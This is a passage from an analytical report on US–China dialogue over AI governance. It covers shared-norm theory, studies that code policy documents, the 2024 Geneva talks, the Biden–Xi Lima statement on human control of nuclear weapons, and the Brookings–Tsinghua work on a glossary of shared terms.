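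These cases show that misunderstandings exist, but not that they matter more than disagreements. An American who learns how social credit actually works may still object to its blacklists. The list of institutions at the workshop includes no American university, so the workshop is limited evidence about relations between Washington and Beijing. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues expect deep disagreements to remain over the individual's relation to the state and over links between civilian and military research, and they left power politics largely outside their analysis. Much of the friction since 2020 has been over matters like these, including American limits on chip sales, whose purpose both governments understand well.

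### Agreement on practice without agreement on principle

The 2020 paper's more durable argument is about real disagreements. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues borrow the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorised agreement", in which people settle a specific case although they disagree about the underlying theory. Judges do this when they agree on who wins a lawsuit but give different reasons. In the philosopher John Rawls's related idea of an "overlapping consensus", groups with different moral outlooks support the same rule, each on its own grounds. Charles Taylor applied this to human rights, which Western philosophers and Buddhists can both defend even though they disagree about the individual's importance in the cosmos.

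The argument implies that two governments can write a common rule for AI without sharing a theory of ethics. For example, American and Chinese officials might both require a doctor to confirm an AI system's diagnosis, the Americans because patients have a right to a human decision and the Chinese because errors in hospitals cause public anger.

Wong argued in 2009 that norms that everyone can accept for different reasons risk becoming too "thin" to have any moral content, and Søraker acknowledged in 2006 that they might be fragile. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues reply that a norm is sturdier when several traditions each have good reasons to support it. They accept these criticisms where one side imposes its own values on the other in the name of pragmatism, or where nobody has much reason to support the norm.

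The argument that countries can agree on rules without sharing an ethical theory works best for rules that need little interpretation. When an unforeseen case comes up, the parties have to go back to their reasons for accepting the rule, and those reasons differ. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues cite the treaty banning nuclear weapons as an agreement that would have been impossible if countries first had to share an ethical theory. The example is weaker than it looks, because many countries have joined the treaty but none of those with nuclear weapons has, including the United States and China.

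The paper's recommendations were modest and mostly for academics: translate key documents, exchange doctoral students, and rotate the main conferences between continents. The paper also suggested that agreements to avoid threats to safety and security might be easier to start with than agreements on other subjects. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Yi Zeng of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence continued some of the work by chairing a series of annual workshops, the third in December 2022, according to CSER's *The 3rd International Workshop on Cross-cultural AI Ethics and Governance* (2023).

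### What coding 44 documents found

In *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for common ground more systematically. They collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including government policies and companies' governance documents, and read them in the original languages. They marked 430 passages and coded them by risk and governance approach, using categories adapted from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies. A warning that a model may give wrong medical advice, for example, would belong under reliability whichever country it came from. The researchers then graded the overlap as strong, moderate or weak.

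They found strong or moderate overlap in concerns about opaque algorithms and unreliable systems. Both sides wanted to involve many kinds of people and organisations in decisions about AI, and both thought AI itself could help improve safety. The two sides overlapped less on dangerous capabilities, which American laboratories defined and tested for. Chinese laboratories acknowledged this practice but had not adopted it systematically.

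The areas of agreement are useful to know but unsurprising, because no government would oppose reliable AI, and any government can endorse transparency in general terms without committing itself to anything. A negotiator learns more from an overlap when one of the governments had a reason to take the opposite position, as it might on inspections or on limits to open-source models.

The sample has other weaknesses. It contains more than twice as many Chinese documents as American ones, so the number of passages on each side is a poor measure of how much each cares about a subject. It also mixes governments with companies, so a passage from a binding Chinese regulation can fall into the same category as one from an American company's voluntary policy, although the company cannot commit the US government to anything. And public documents don't show positions that governments and companies keep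 private. Coding the Chinese foreign ministry's action plan, for instance, would reveal nothing about what officials might accept on military AI in private.

### Sorting topics by sensitivity and track

Two governments can share a concern and still have good reasons not to discuss it in detail. In *Topics for track IIs*, Guest and Williams (2024) screened topics for unofficial talks by asking what participants might give away. They worried that experts could pass on knowledge that helps a rival build AI with military uses, which they call proliferation, or reveal capabilities of their own country's systems that their government would prefer to keep secret.

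Many topics passed both tests. Experts could compare countries' experience of regulation, such as whether one regulator works better than several, or discuss published research on how AI might cause a catastrophe. They could also discuss "red lines" that no developer should cross, and some technical safety methods that do little to make a model more powerful. Guest and Williams were more cautious about topics that depend on unpublished results or on the details of how companies protect their models from theft. They did not weigh the danger of leaks against the benefits of talking, and they did not cover American export controls on China.

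In *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, a January 2025 report for the Oxford Martin School, Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues also looked for shared topics but narrowed them down differently. They started with common ground in more than 40 documents, set aside topics that were too sensitive or tied to existing tensions between the two countries, and considered whether official or unofficial talks suited the rest. The same eight people wrote the paper on 44 documents, which came out four months later, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence.

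Their four recommendations divide the work as follows.

| Who would talk | About what |
|---|---|
| The two governments, in Track I | National security, including tests for dangerous capabilities and keeping such capabilities from non-state actors |
| Governments and companies, in existing standards bodies or new forums | Technical standards for reliability, robustness (working properly in unusual or hostile conditions) and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) |
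| International industry groups, which could admit Chinese companies or set up a separate dialogue with them | Content provenance in particular, meaning ways to record where an image, video or text came from |
| Experts, in Track II | New approaches to safety and governance on which the two sides may already have common ground |

The division is sensible because only governments can make commitments about national security, while experts can try out ideas that no official wants to be seen proposing. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, likewise suggested in July that Track II should handle the less sensitive subjects.

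However, the first recommendation does not follow from the count of shared passages alone. The researchers put dangerous capabilities at the top of the official agenda even though American and Chinese laboratories behaved differently on that subject. They were presumably also judging how much harm such capabilities could do, which is a reasonable way to choose a topic.

Chinese researchers have drawn up their own lists, which give this recommendation independent support. After Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold AI talks, Wang and Zhu of Tsinghua University wrote *中美人工智能对话可以谈些什么* ("What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-US AI Dialogue"). They saw some consensus on basic principles for military AI but expected more from talks on fighting crime and terrorism and on AI's effects on society. A 2026 commentary from Tsinghua CISS, the university's centre for international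 security, divides the risks into misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions, and effects on society as a whole, and identifies misuse as the clearest opening for early cooperation.

Setting sensitive topics aside disadvantages China more than the United States, because an agenda that leaves out chip restrictions is already closer to what Washington wants. The timing of the Oxford Martin report was also unlucky. It came out on 20 January 2025, the day President Trump took office and revoked his predecessor's main executive order on AI. The new administration did not necessarily share the common ground found in Biden-era documents.

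### Model testing as an example

Model testing is a possible shared topic because both sides expect developers to evaluate the safety of their models, but the evaluations have different priorities. In an American laboratory's safety framework, an evaluation usually tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a network, and the company chooses its safeguards accordingly. The *anquan pinggu* (安全评估, "safety assessment" or "security assessment") that China requires for public chatbots examines what the model will tell the public and puts political content first.

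Some Chinese testing has since moved towards the American meaning. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites an assessment that the Shanghai AI Laboratory's evaluations of frontier risks now show "closer convergence" with those in the United States and Britain and use some of the same methods. The paper also examines how China could make tests for dangerous capabilities compulsory by extending its existing requirements for generative AI. That would bring the two meanings much closer together, but China does not yet require such tests nationally.

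Even where both sides mean the same kind of test, they cannot share every detail of it. In May 2026 the Carnegie Endowment (2026) described testing in both countries as young and largely without common standards, and suggested that the two governments discuss how to organise red teams, which try to make a model misbehave before its release. It advised against revealing the prompts that testers use to extract sensitive data, or the specialist knowledge of subjects such as biology that developers feed into models. Guest and Williams note that if a developer merely admits that it has started testing for a particular dangerous capability, its rivals may conclude that its models are close to having it.

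The two sides still share a topic, but it is much narrower than "safety evaluation". Testers from the two countries could compare how they choose and instruct a red team, or how they notice that a model is performing badly on purpose. They could not accept each other's passing results, because a Chinese pass may depend partly on how the model answers political questions, and they should not exchange detailed questions about pathogens. Among the Chinese scholars quoted by AI Safety in China, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University proposes technical exchanges on evaluation, and Cai Cuihong proposes reciprocal exchanges that include evaluation methods and red teaming.

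### Whether different aims defeat shared words

The difficulty with testing may reflect a more general problem. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) maps the concepts that surround words such as "safety" in official American, European and Chinese policy texts from 2023 to 2025. The American texts present AI as a system to improve through the market, while the Chinese texts present it as part of society's infrastructure, which the state manages as a whole. The paper concludes that governments use the same terms to refer to different things, which it calls "structural incommensurability". If this is right, coding makes the problem harder to see, because coders take each passage out of context before comparing it with others.

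Readers of policy documents also tend to find what they are looking for. Camp and Bachman (2025) reviewed both countries' policy statements too, in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a paper from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories. They emphasised disagreement over the role of the United Nations and the values AI rules should reflect, but still recommended talks, with more scientists and technical experts involved.

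Past agreements give the objection some force. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, the former US diplomat Kimmel recalls that the two governments promised in 2015 not to steal trade secrets online "with the intent of providing competitive advantages" to companies. Neither side trusted the other to judge intent, and the agreement was short-lived and impossible to enforce. A negotiator could also have misjudged China's stated support for a ban on autonomous weapons, which, ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues note, covered use on the battlefield but not development or production.

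In both cases, however, the problem was wording that did not make clear what was forbidden. Different aims matter much less when they lead to the same specific action. The US government may want to stop terrorists from getting help with a biological weapon in order to protect Americans, and the Chinese government may want to do so to protect the state and social stability. Either aim gives a developer the same reason to make its model refuse. A promise of "controllable" AI does not lead to a shared action in this way, because the word has a second meaning in Chinese that concerns supply chains.

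Content provenance falls between these cases. Both governments have a use for a label showing that a video is AI-generated. But American companies would have good reason to refuse a hidden code that identifies who posted the video, since Chinese censors could use the code too. The industry talks that Siddiqui and colleagues recommend could therefore produce agreement on the label but not the code. Negotiators could find such limits before they agree on a rule's wording by asking each side for examples of what would break the rule.

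Official talks may make little progress even on a well-defined topic. Before the September 2026 summit, Kimmel asked 13 people to rate twelve possible topics, some of them from the Oxford Martin report, for value and the chance of meaningful progress. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in government dialogues with China, and six worked on Track II talks or AI safety. Both groups thought cooperation on the topics was valuable. But the former officials gave a better than even chance of progress to only two, nuclear risk and the use of new models to repair weaknesses in open-source software. The other six were more hopeful about nearly every topic. When Kimmel combined value with feasibility, the leading topics included misuse for chemical, biological or nuclear attacks, biosecurity controls on models, and risks from non-state actors. This result fits the first Oxford Martin recommendation.

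The poll is small, and Kimmel found the participants through professional contacts and referrals. Those with experience of official talks had served only on the American side. But the participants' pessimism has a basis in past events, which a comparison of documents would not reveal. China suspended several military, law enforcement and climate dialogues after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022. During the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023, the US defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on a crisis line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call.

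## The 2024 Geneva talks and the statement on nuclear weapons

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They reached no agreement and held no second round while Joe Biden was president. But six months after the Geneva talks, Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### From Woodside to Geneva

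On 15 November 2023, Biden and Xi met in Woodside, near San Francisco, and agreed that their governments should talk about AI. The two sides' official summaries of the meeting differ on the purpose of the talks. In the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), the leaders "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems". The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) lists talks on AI as an area of "dialogue and cooperation", next to a working group on narcotics, and does not mention AI risks. The Carnegie Endowment called the agreement a "modest deliverable" at the time and noted that the Chinese wording was vaguer.

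The Chinese readout is much more specific about technology restrictions. Xi told Biden that American export controls, investment screening and sanctions seriously hurt China's legitimate interests, and that stifling China's technological progress deprived its people of their right to development. He asked for "tangible steps" to lift the sanctions. Beijing had therefore linked AI talks to a wider complaint before the two sides had set a date for them.

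The meeting took six months to arrange. In February 2024, analysts quoted in Axios' *What U.S.–China cooperation on AI could look like* doubted that the two countries even agreed on which problems to solve. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thought it likely that neither side "fundamentally understands" the other's systems for AI standards, testing and certification. Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Foreign Minister Wang Yi agreed to hold formal talks when they met in Beijing that April, according to Martina and Hunnicutt's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*.

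Shortly before the meeting, the two governments described its agenda differently. American officials told reporters that they wanted to exchange views on technical risks, with an emphasis on advanced systems, and expected no particular deliverables. They ruled out technical collaboration and joint frontier research, and said that "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation", as Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024) reported. The Chinese foreign ministry's agenda, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), covered technological risks, global governance and "other issues of respective concern", a phrase broad enough to include the chip controls that the Americans had excluded.

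### Who sat on each side

The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) and Geopolitechs' translation of the Chinese readout identify the delegations.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council; Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology | Yang Tao, director-general for North American and Oceanian affairs at the Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
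| Other participants | Officials from the White House, State Department and Commerce Department | Officials from the Ministry of Science and Technology, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the National Development and Reform Commission, the Cyberspace Administration and the Communist Party's Office of the Central Foreign Affairs Commission |

The leaders' jobs suggest that the two governments had different purposes. Both Americans worked on technology and its consequences for national security. Yang Tao headed the department that manages China's relations with the United States, so Beijing seems to have treated AI as another issue in that relationship. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that China could have chosen its foreign ministry's arms control department instead.

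The American delegation also included officials from the Commerce Department, which administers the chip controls and also housed the US AI Safety Institute. Because of this second role, their presence does not prove that Washington was ready to discuss the controls, but it meant that Chinese officials could complain about them directly to the department responsible.

Neither list includes a defence ministry. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) says the meeting focused on military applications. American officials had said beforehand that military uses would come up, but neither government's readout mentions them.

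Several American writers blame the poor result on a mismatch between the delegations. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks in detail, while China brought foreign policy experts who wanted to lift export controls. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, says more bluntly that China "sent diplomats who complained". McGuire led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, so he knows the subject well but is also defending his own side's preparation.

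This account looks too simple, because four of the Chinese bodies on the lists, including the Cyberspace Administration, fund, plan or regulate technology. The Asia Society paper also disagrees with Singer and McGuire about the Americans, describing generalists running the talks on both sides and technical expertise as "sorely lacking". The lists show that China sent more than diplomats, but they cannot settle who was better prepared, because an agency's name does not reveal whether it sent an engineer or someone from its international office.

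### What each side asked for

According to McGuire, the American experts set out the areas of greatest shared risk. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports, citing four people who attended, that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic, almost theoretical, and quickly turned to export controls. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, later said that Chinese officials naturally regard any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap".

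The dismissal is odd in hindsight, because four months later the standards committee TC260 included a loss-of-control scenario in its first safety framework. Some Chinese officials were presumably already thinking about the danger when their colleagues dismissed it in Geneva. The delegation may have seen little reason to discuss it with a government that was restricting China's supply of chips, or the diplomats in charge may not have known about the committee's work.

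According to the White House readout, the Americans also raised concerns about "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC". In American discussions of AI safety, "misuse" usually means crime or terrorism, but here the Americans were accusing the Chinese state. Martina and Hunnicutt reported that, before the meeting, a US official had complained that China's rapid deployment of AI in its civilian, military and national security sectors often undermined the security of the United States and its allies. A Chinese delegate could reasonably have heard the concern about misuse as an attack on China's policies rather than an invitation to manage a common risk.

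China's main request was relief from American limits on technology transfer. The Geopolitechs translation of its readout records a "stern stance" on these restrictions. CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), published on the Chinese government's English website, refers to a "solemn position" on American "restrictions and repression". This complaint is the only open criticism of the United States in the Chinese readout.

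Chinese representatives also proposed that the two countries consider joint research and development on AI, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024). Neither readout mentions the proposal, and American officials had publicly ruled out such work days earlier. Joint projects would have given Chinese researchers contact with American methods, and they would have been hard to reconcile with a policy of denying China the chips that such research needs. Both effects would have suited China and given American officials reason to refuse.

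China's third request was a larger role for the United Nations, which it wanted as the "main channel" for governing AI. China-US Focus attributes this partly to a wish to stop American companies or the US government from dominating the rules, and partly to a wish to appeal to developing countries without leading AI firms. American officials also worked through the UN but gave more attention to the G7, to which China does not belong. The two governments co-sponsored each other's General Assembly resolutions on AI in 2024. This was a sign of goodwill, but such resolutions are not binding, and neither country had to change its policies to support them.

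### Why no second round followed

After the Geneva talks, a Geopolitechs commentary predicted a second meeting because both governments had described the first as constructive and spoken of continuing. In June 2024, Nathaniel Fick, the US ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy, said the US government wanted to continue the talks and suggested exchanging information about how to align frontier AI systems with human values. No second round took place before Biden left office in January 2025.

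If the mismatch between delegations was the cause, the remedy is fairly easy. MacCarthy and Schonander advise both governments to pair senior officials with technical experts from the key agencies. This would help if officials wanted to compare tests but lacked the knowledge to do so. But governments choose delegates to suit their aims, and a Chinese engineer instructed to raise chip controls would still have raised them. Even Singer attributes the problem to the two sides having "expected to have different conversations".

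Chinese writers put more weight on US chip controls. In November 2024, Sun and Zhang wrote that American suppression of China's technology sector had significantly dampened China's willingness to achieve results on AI. One possible solution was for Washington to ease its limits on advanced chips in return for Chinese commitments on safety, but the Americans had ruled this out before they arrived in Geneva. Singer thinks they should refuse such a "chips for safety" deal again.

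McGuire draws the opposite conclusion from the same behaviour. He thinks Beijing uses safety talks to gain access to technology, so the United States should keep chips off the agenda and tighten controls on them. He put China eight months behind the United States in 2026 and thought stricter controls could widen the gap to 18 or 24 months. He argues that China would then have more reason to accept limits on AI, because they would also bind a much stronger rival. An opinion article in Townhall (2026) likewise claims that the Geneva talks produced nothing because the United States had no leverage.

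The leverage argument has some logic, since countries rarely accept limits while they expect to catch up. But Washington already had chip controls in 2024, and China complained about them but made no concessions. Tighter controls might make China more willing to accept limits, or they might confirm the suspicion that safety talks are a trap. It is impossible to tell which from the Geneva meeting.

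Asia Society's paper notes that the Geneva channel and Center's post at the State Department did not survive the change of administration, and attributes this mainly to the lack of any institution with both technical capacity and authority over frontier models. RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024) had warned a week after Geneva that a Trump administration might suspend the talks. The change of administration explains the absence of further talks in 2025 better than in the eight months between Geneva and Trump's inauguration. The approaching election may have made Chinese officials reluctant to commit to the channel, but Xi still endorsed a statement with Biden after Trump had won.

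The explanations therefore fit different periods. The dispute over chips was probably the main reason there was no second general meeting in 2024, and the new administration then let the channel lapse. Kimmel recalls, however, that in 2024 the two governments launched a working group on nuclear command and control, a much narrower subject, and made progress on it.

### What the Lima statement covers

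Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they agreed that it was necessary to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The same phrase appears in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024). The governments issued no joint document, so the "Lima statement" consists of matching sentences in the two readouts.

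In another sentence of the American readout, the leaders stress the need to consider the risks of military AI carefully and to develop it prudently and responsibly. China's main readout omits this sentence, but *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published less than four hours later, includes it, along with the need to address the risks of AI systems. China had accepted the sentence on military AI but given it less prominence, so anyone who compared only the main readouts would wrongly conclude that China had rejected it.

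The sentence on nuclear weapons does not contain the term "AI", although both governments placed it in their paragraphs on AI. Read literally, it rules out any machine that could launch a nuclear weapon without a human decision, whether or not the machine uses AI. The two presidents affirmed a need but did not promise to do or stop doing anything in particular.

The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the steps that lead up to it. Early-warning systems collect data from satellites and radar, and software may help to judge whether an attack is under way. If an AI system mistook a satellite launch for a missile, and a president with ten minutes to respond ordered a counterattack, the decision would comply with the statement because a human made it, even though the error began with a machine. The statement also does not define "human control", so an officer who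 approves whatever the computer recommends might satisfy the wording while exercising very little judgement.

The sentence on nuclear weapons also does not cover conventional weapons. The more general sentence on military AI does, but it does not specify what prudence means for a drone or a targeting program. Neither sentence provides for verification. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but they cannot show whether software in a command centre is allowed to act on its own, and neither military is likely to let the other inspect that software. The two presidents spoke only for their own countries, so the statement does not cover Russia or the other nuclear powers.

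### Why the presidents could agree on this

The two governments could agree on the statement because neither had to give up anything it wanted. The United States had made its own commitment to human control in 2022, and the State Department had been urging China and Russia to match it. Chinese leaders also have no obvious wish to let a machine start a nuclear war. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan said he did not believe anyone was about to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI.

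The subject also avoided the disputes that had hindered the Geneva talks, since a statement about nuclear decisions requires no position on what chatbots may say about politics or on China's access to chips. Xi complained about the chip controls in Lima too, criticising the American policy of "small yard, high fences", which means strict limits on a small set of sensitive technologies. Biden defended the policy, but the leaders still endorsed the nuclear statement at the same meeting. The dispute over chips evidently did not block every agreement on AI, though it may have blocked those that would have required concessions from China.

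Some preparation had also taken place in unofficial talks between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University. According to Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), these talks let experts explore new issues before governments had fully developed their positions.

China was more cautious about wider commitments on military AI. It had declined to join an American-written declaration on responsible military use, which more than 50 other governments supported. A reporter in Lima reminded Sullivan that China had recently refused to sign a text excluding AI from nuclear launches at a meeting in Seoul, and asked what had changed. Sullivan would not explain China's decision and said only that "we did not have this agreement at Woodside". China may have objected to other parts of the Seoul text, or preferred to deal with Washington directly as an equal.

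### Symbol or precedent

Sheehan had suggested the pledge nine months before Lima, calling it "not a huge sacrifice" but "meaningful symbolism". Sceptics can doubt that the symbolism was meaningful, because the statement changed no plans if neither country intended to automate a nuclear launch, and a government that later changed its mind could do so in secret. China-US Focus had warned in June 2024 that parallel statements would be difficult to verify and enforce. McGuire adds that China has a poor record of keeping its arms control commitments. Sullivan had no assurance that the Trump administration would carry the agreement forward.

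Yet the statement was something of a concession by China, which had resisted American requests for it and had just refused the Seoul text. Xi endorsed a position that other governments can now quote back at Beijing. The sentence also outlasted the Geneva channel. In October 2026, a programme by the state broadcaster's news service, 央视新闻, still presented both the nuclear sentence and the one on military AI as steps towards the new talks with Washington.

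MacCarthy and Schonander see the Lima statement as a possible model because neither side's restraint depended on the other's. Each government kept humans in control for its own reasons, and the two negotiated only when and how to say so. The same method could work for other precautions that both countries already favour, such as testing models before release. It would help much less where one government had to give up an advantage, because that government would want proof that the other had done the same.

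Chinese and American specialists have suggested ways to extend the statement. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University wants to bring in other nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia, and to add more detailed rules for assessing and controlling risks. He considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications unrealistic, so he asks the two governments to agree on red lines within those systems, according to AI Safety in China's summary. The American think tank CNAS (2026) proposes that the leaders update the existing American principles on military AI and have their armed forces work out the details.

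Getting other countries to sign the statement would be the easier way to extend it, at least where they already accept the principle. Setting red lines for AI inside command systems would do more to prevent a war that starts with a false alarm, but each military would have to discuss where it uses AI in warning and communications. Both militaries have strong reasons to keep that secret, since an enemy could use the information to deceive or disable those systems.

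## The Brookings-Tsinghua talks and their work on shared terms

The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) began unofficial talks on AI and national security in October 2019, more than four years before officials met in Geneva. The two institutions had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026).

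### Who takes part and how the sessions work

Participants from both sides described the talks in a public Brookings webinar, *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). Chris Meserole, who helped start the talks, had worried that each country would build up military AI because the other was doing so, and that they had so little contact they might end up in a conflict neither wanted. He expected any rules to spread from the two leading powers to other countries, as some nuclear norms had.

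The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation paid for the meetings, which took place in neutral countries or, during the pandemic, by video. Colin Kahl, a former under secretary of defence, has led the American team in recent years. The Chinese team consists mostly of university scholars, with some retired military officers.

Nearly 40 people attended the twelfth round, held in Munich in February 2025, according to Tsinghua CISS's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue Round XII* (2025). Xiao Qian of CISS and a former US Air Force test chief led a session on more than 20 risk terms. Michael Sellitto of the AI company Anthropic chaired another on how to grade risks, and a third simulated the use of AI in military command.

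In the early rounds, the teams also exchanged memos on how AI systems fail. Meserole thought these were among the most useful documents, because a country that believes its rival is ignorant of the dangers has a reason to neglect safety too. The memos showed that experts on both sides understood the dangers, but not whether either military would act on that knowledge.

Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution wrote war games in which an AI-enabled weapon caused an accident and the players could not tell whose weapon it was. When the American and Chinese teams met in person, their members played on the same side. The teams took turns proposing scenarios, and Schneider found that their different choices revealed what each feared most.

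The participants published nothing about the talks for the first few years. R. David Edelman, an American member, said on a Brookings podcast in July 2026 that governments can pick up ideas from such talks or walk away with "total deniability". He added that officials have no time for 100-hour discussions of their own.

Ideas reach officials largely through personal contacts. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) covers a series of US-China talks without naming the organisers. The American participants met Pentagon officials before the Thailand meeting and planned to see them again afterwards. One former official described debriefing old colleagues "over a beer" and hoped the Chinese did the same. The Brookings team also includes former officials who could pass on ideas in this way.

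### How the teams wrote the glossary

Early in the talks, the participants realised they lacked shared definitions. According to Tsinghua CISS, they set up a working group on terminology at the seventh round, and each side agreed to explain the terms in its own words before they compared explanations. The Chinese experts proposed 64 terms and the Americans 42, and Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) reports that they reached "joint interpretation" on 25.

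The Brookings and Tsinghua teams published two parallel glossaries, not a single agreed text. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, from April 2024, explains that the teams chose to compare their governments' published definitions instead of looking for minimal definitions both sides could accept. The American definitions come largely from Pentagon documents, and many of the Chinese ones from military reference works and national standards.

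Both teams published their first glossary entries in 2024. At the Munich meeting in 2025 they proposed 20 terms for AI risks, and each team defined nine, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The Chinese team dated its entry on loss of control 28 December 2025, and the American team added one more term of its own three weeks later.

The table compares four entries from Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) with their Chinese counterparts from Tsinghua CISS. The Chinese entry on loss of control comes from *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), and the other three come from *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024).

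| Term | American experts | Chinese experts |
|---|---|---|
| Unmanned system | A machine that carries out missions with no operator aboard, excluding missiles and artillery | Almost the same, without the exclusion |
| Autonomous weapon | Once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator | No single definition, but a division into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" weapons |
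| Meaningful human control | Operators make informed decisions, know enough to judge whether an attack is lawful, and have proper training and a tested weapon | People confirm critical steps, such as verifying the target and carrying out the strike |
| Loss of control | People cannot direct or oversee an AI system | A system does not follow the aims people intended, or people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene |

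The definitions of an unmanned system nearly match, but a treaty that limited such systems would still have to specify whether it covered missiles.

The entries on autonomous weapons differ much more. The Chinese experts took theirs from a paper their government submitted to the United Nations in 2022. In that paper, an unacceptable weapon is lethal, acts without any human involvement, cannot be stopped once activated, kills indiscriminately and learns in ways that people cannot predict. If a drone picks its own targets but an operator can call it back, it is an autonomous weapon under the American definition. But it does not have all five Chinese features, so a ban on "unacceptable" weapons would apparently not cover it. Few commanders would want a weapon with all five, so such a ban would restrict either military very little.

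In defining meaningful human control, the American experts focus on how much the operator understands, while the Chinese experts focus on when a person has to approve. An officer who approves each strike after a two-second glance at the screen would probably meet the Chinese definition but not the American one. A ship's defences that fire automatically after a well-informed officer switches them on could meet only the American definition. The Chinese team notes that "meaningful human control" is "not an official military term" in China. The Pentagon's directive refers instead to "appropriate levels of human judgment", so diplomats who agreed on the term would be using a phrase that neither military has adopted.

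The core definitions of loss of control are close, but the first half of the Chinese one is broader. It would cover an AI agent that departed from its intended aims by deleting the wrong files, even if its operator stopped it at once and people were therefore still in control. The Chinese entry also keeps the framework's wider use of the term for weapons knowledge that reaches terrorists. Its author, the military lawyer Li Qiang, suggests borrowing two tests from international law on when a state controls an armed group. The first is whether the state organised and planned the group's operations in general, and the second is whether it ordered the particular act. The second, stricter test would be hard to meet for an AI agent that chooses its own steps.

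### What shared definitions can and cannot do

The glossaries help negotiators ask better questions. An American who hears a Chinese proposal to ban autonomous weapons can ask at once whether a weapon needs all five features to fall under the ban. Without a glossary, finding this out can take much longer. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who took part in the Thailand series, told DefenseScoop that the two sides had been "talking past each other" on these weapons until they put their definitions in writing.

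But the definitions are not binding. The American experts state that theirs are unofficial and that government policy will supersede them. Some would also need changes before officials could use them. The American team defines a catastrophic risk as one that would permanently harm at least 20% of a nation's population or make half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable. A pandemic that killed 30 million Americans, less than a tenth of the population, might not qualify. A government that waited for that threshold before alerting the other would alert it far too late.

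Agreeing on a word such as "reliable" also doesn't settle how reliable a system has to be. In the Thailand series, a Chinese official shocked the Americans during a discussion of error rates by suggesting a "75% safety level", although the official may have been joking. A definition can't be used to prove that anyone is following a rule, either. Lu Chuanying, a member of the Chinese team, said in the webinar that countries had spent years on norms for responsible behaviour in cyberspace, but then accused each other of breaking them because compliance was hard to verify.

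Some differences also persist because they are useful. Dong Ting, who worked on the Chinese glossary, argues in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (Dong 2025) that countries and companies promote accounts of AI risk that suit their own interests. A narrow definition of unacceptable weapons leaves China's military more freedom, and explanation will not remove the incentive to keep it.

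The teams have also disagreed about how AI will develop. In the 2025 webinar, Ryan Hass of Brookings said that his Chinese colleagues seemed more sceptical about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities at most tasks. Lu doubted that current methods would produce AGI, though Xiao Qian said that Chinese experts were divided. Xiao (2026) writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that by September 2026 the chief executive of the Chinese developer DeepSeek and a co-founder of Z.ai were discussing AGI publicly.

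### The 2026 essays on non-state actors

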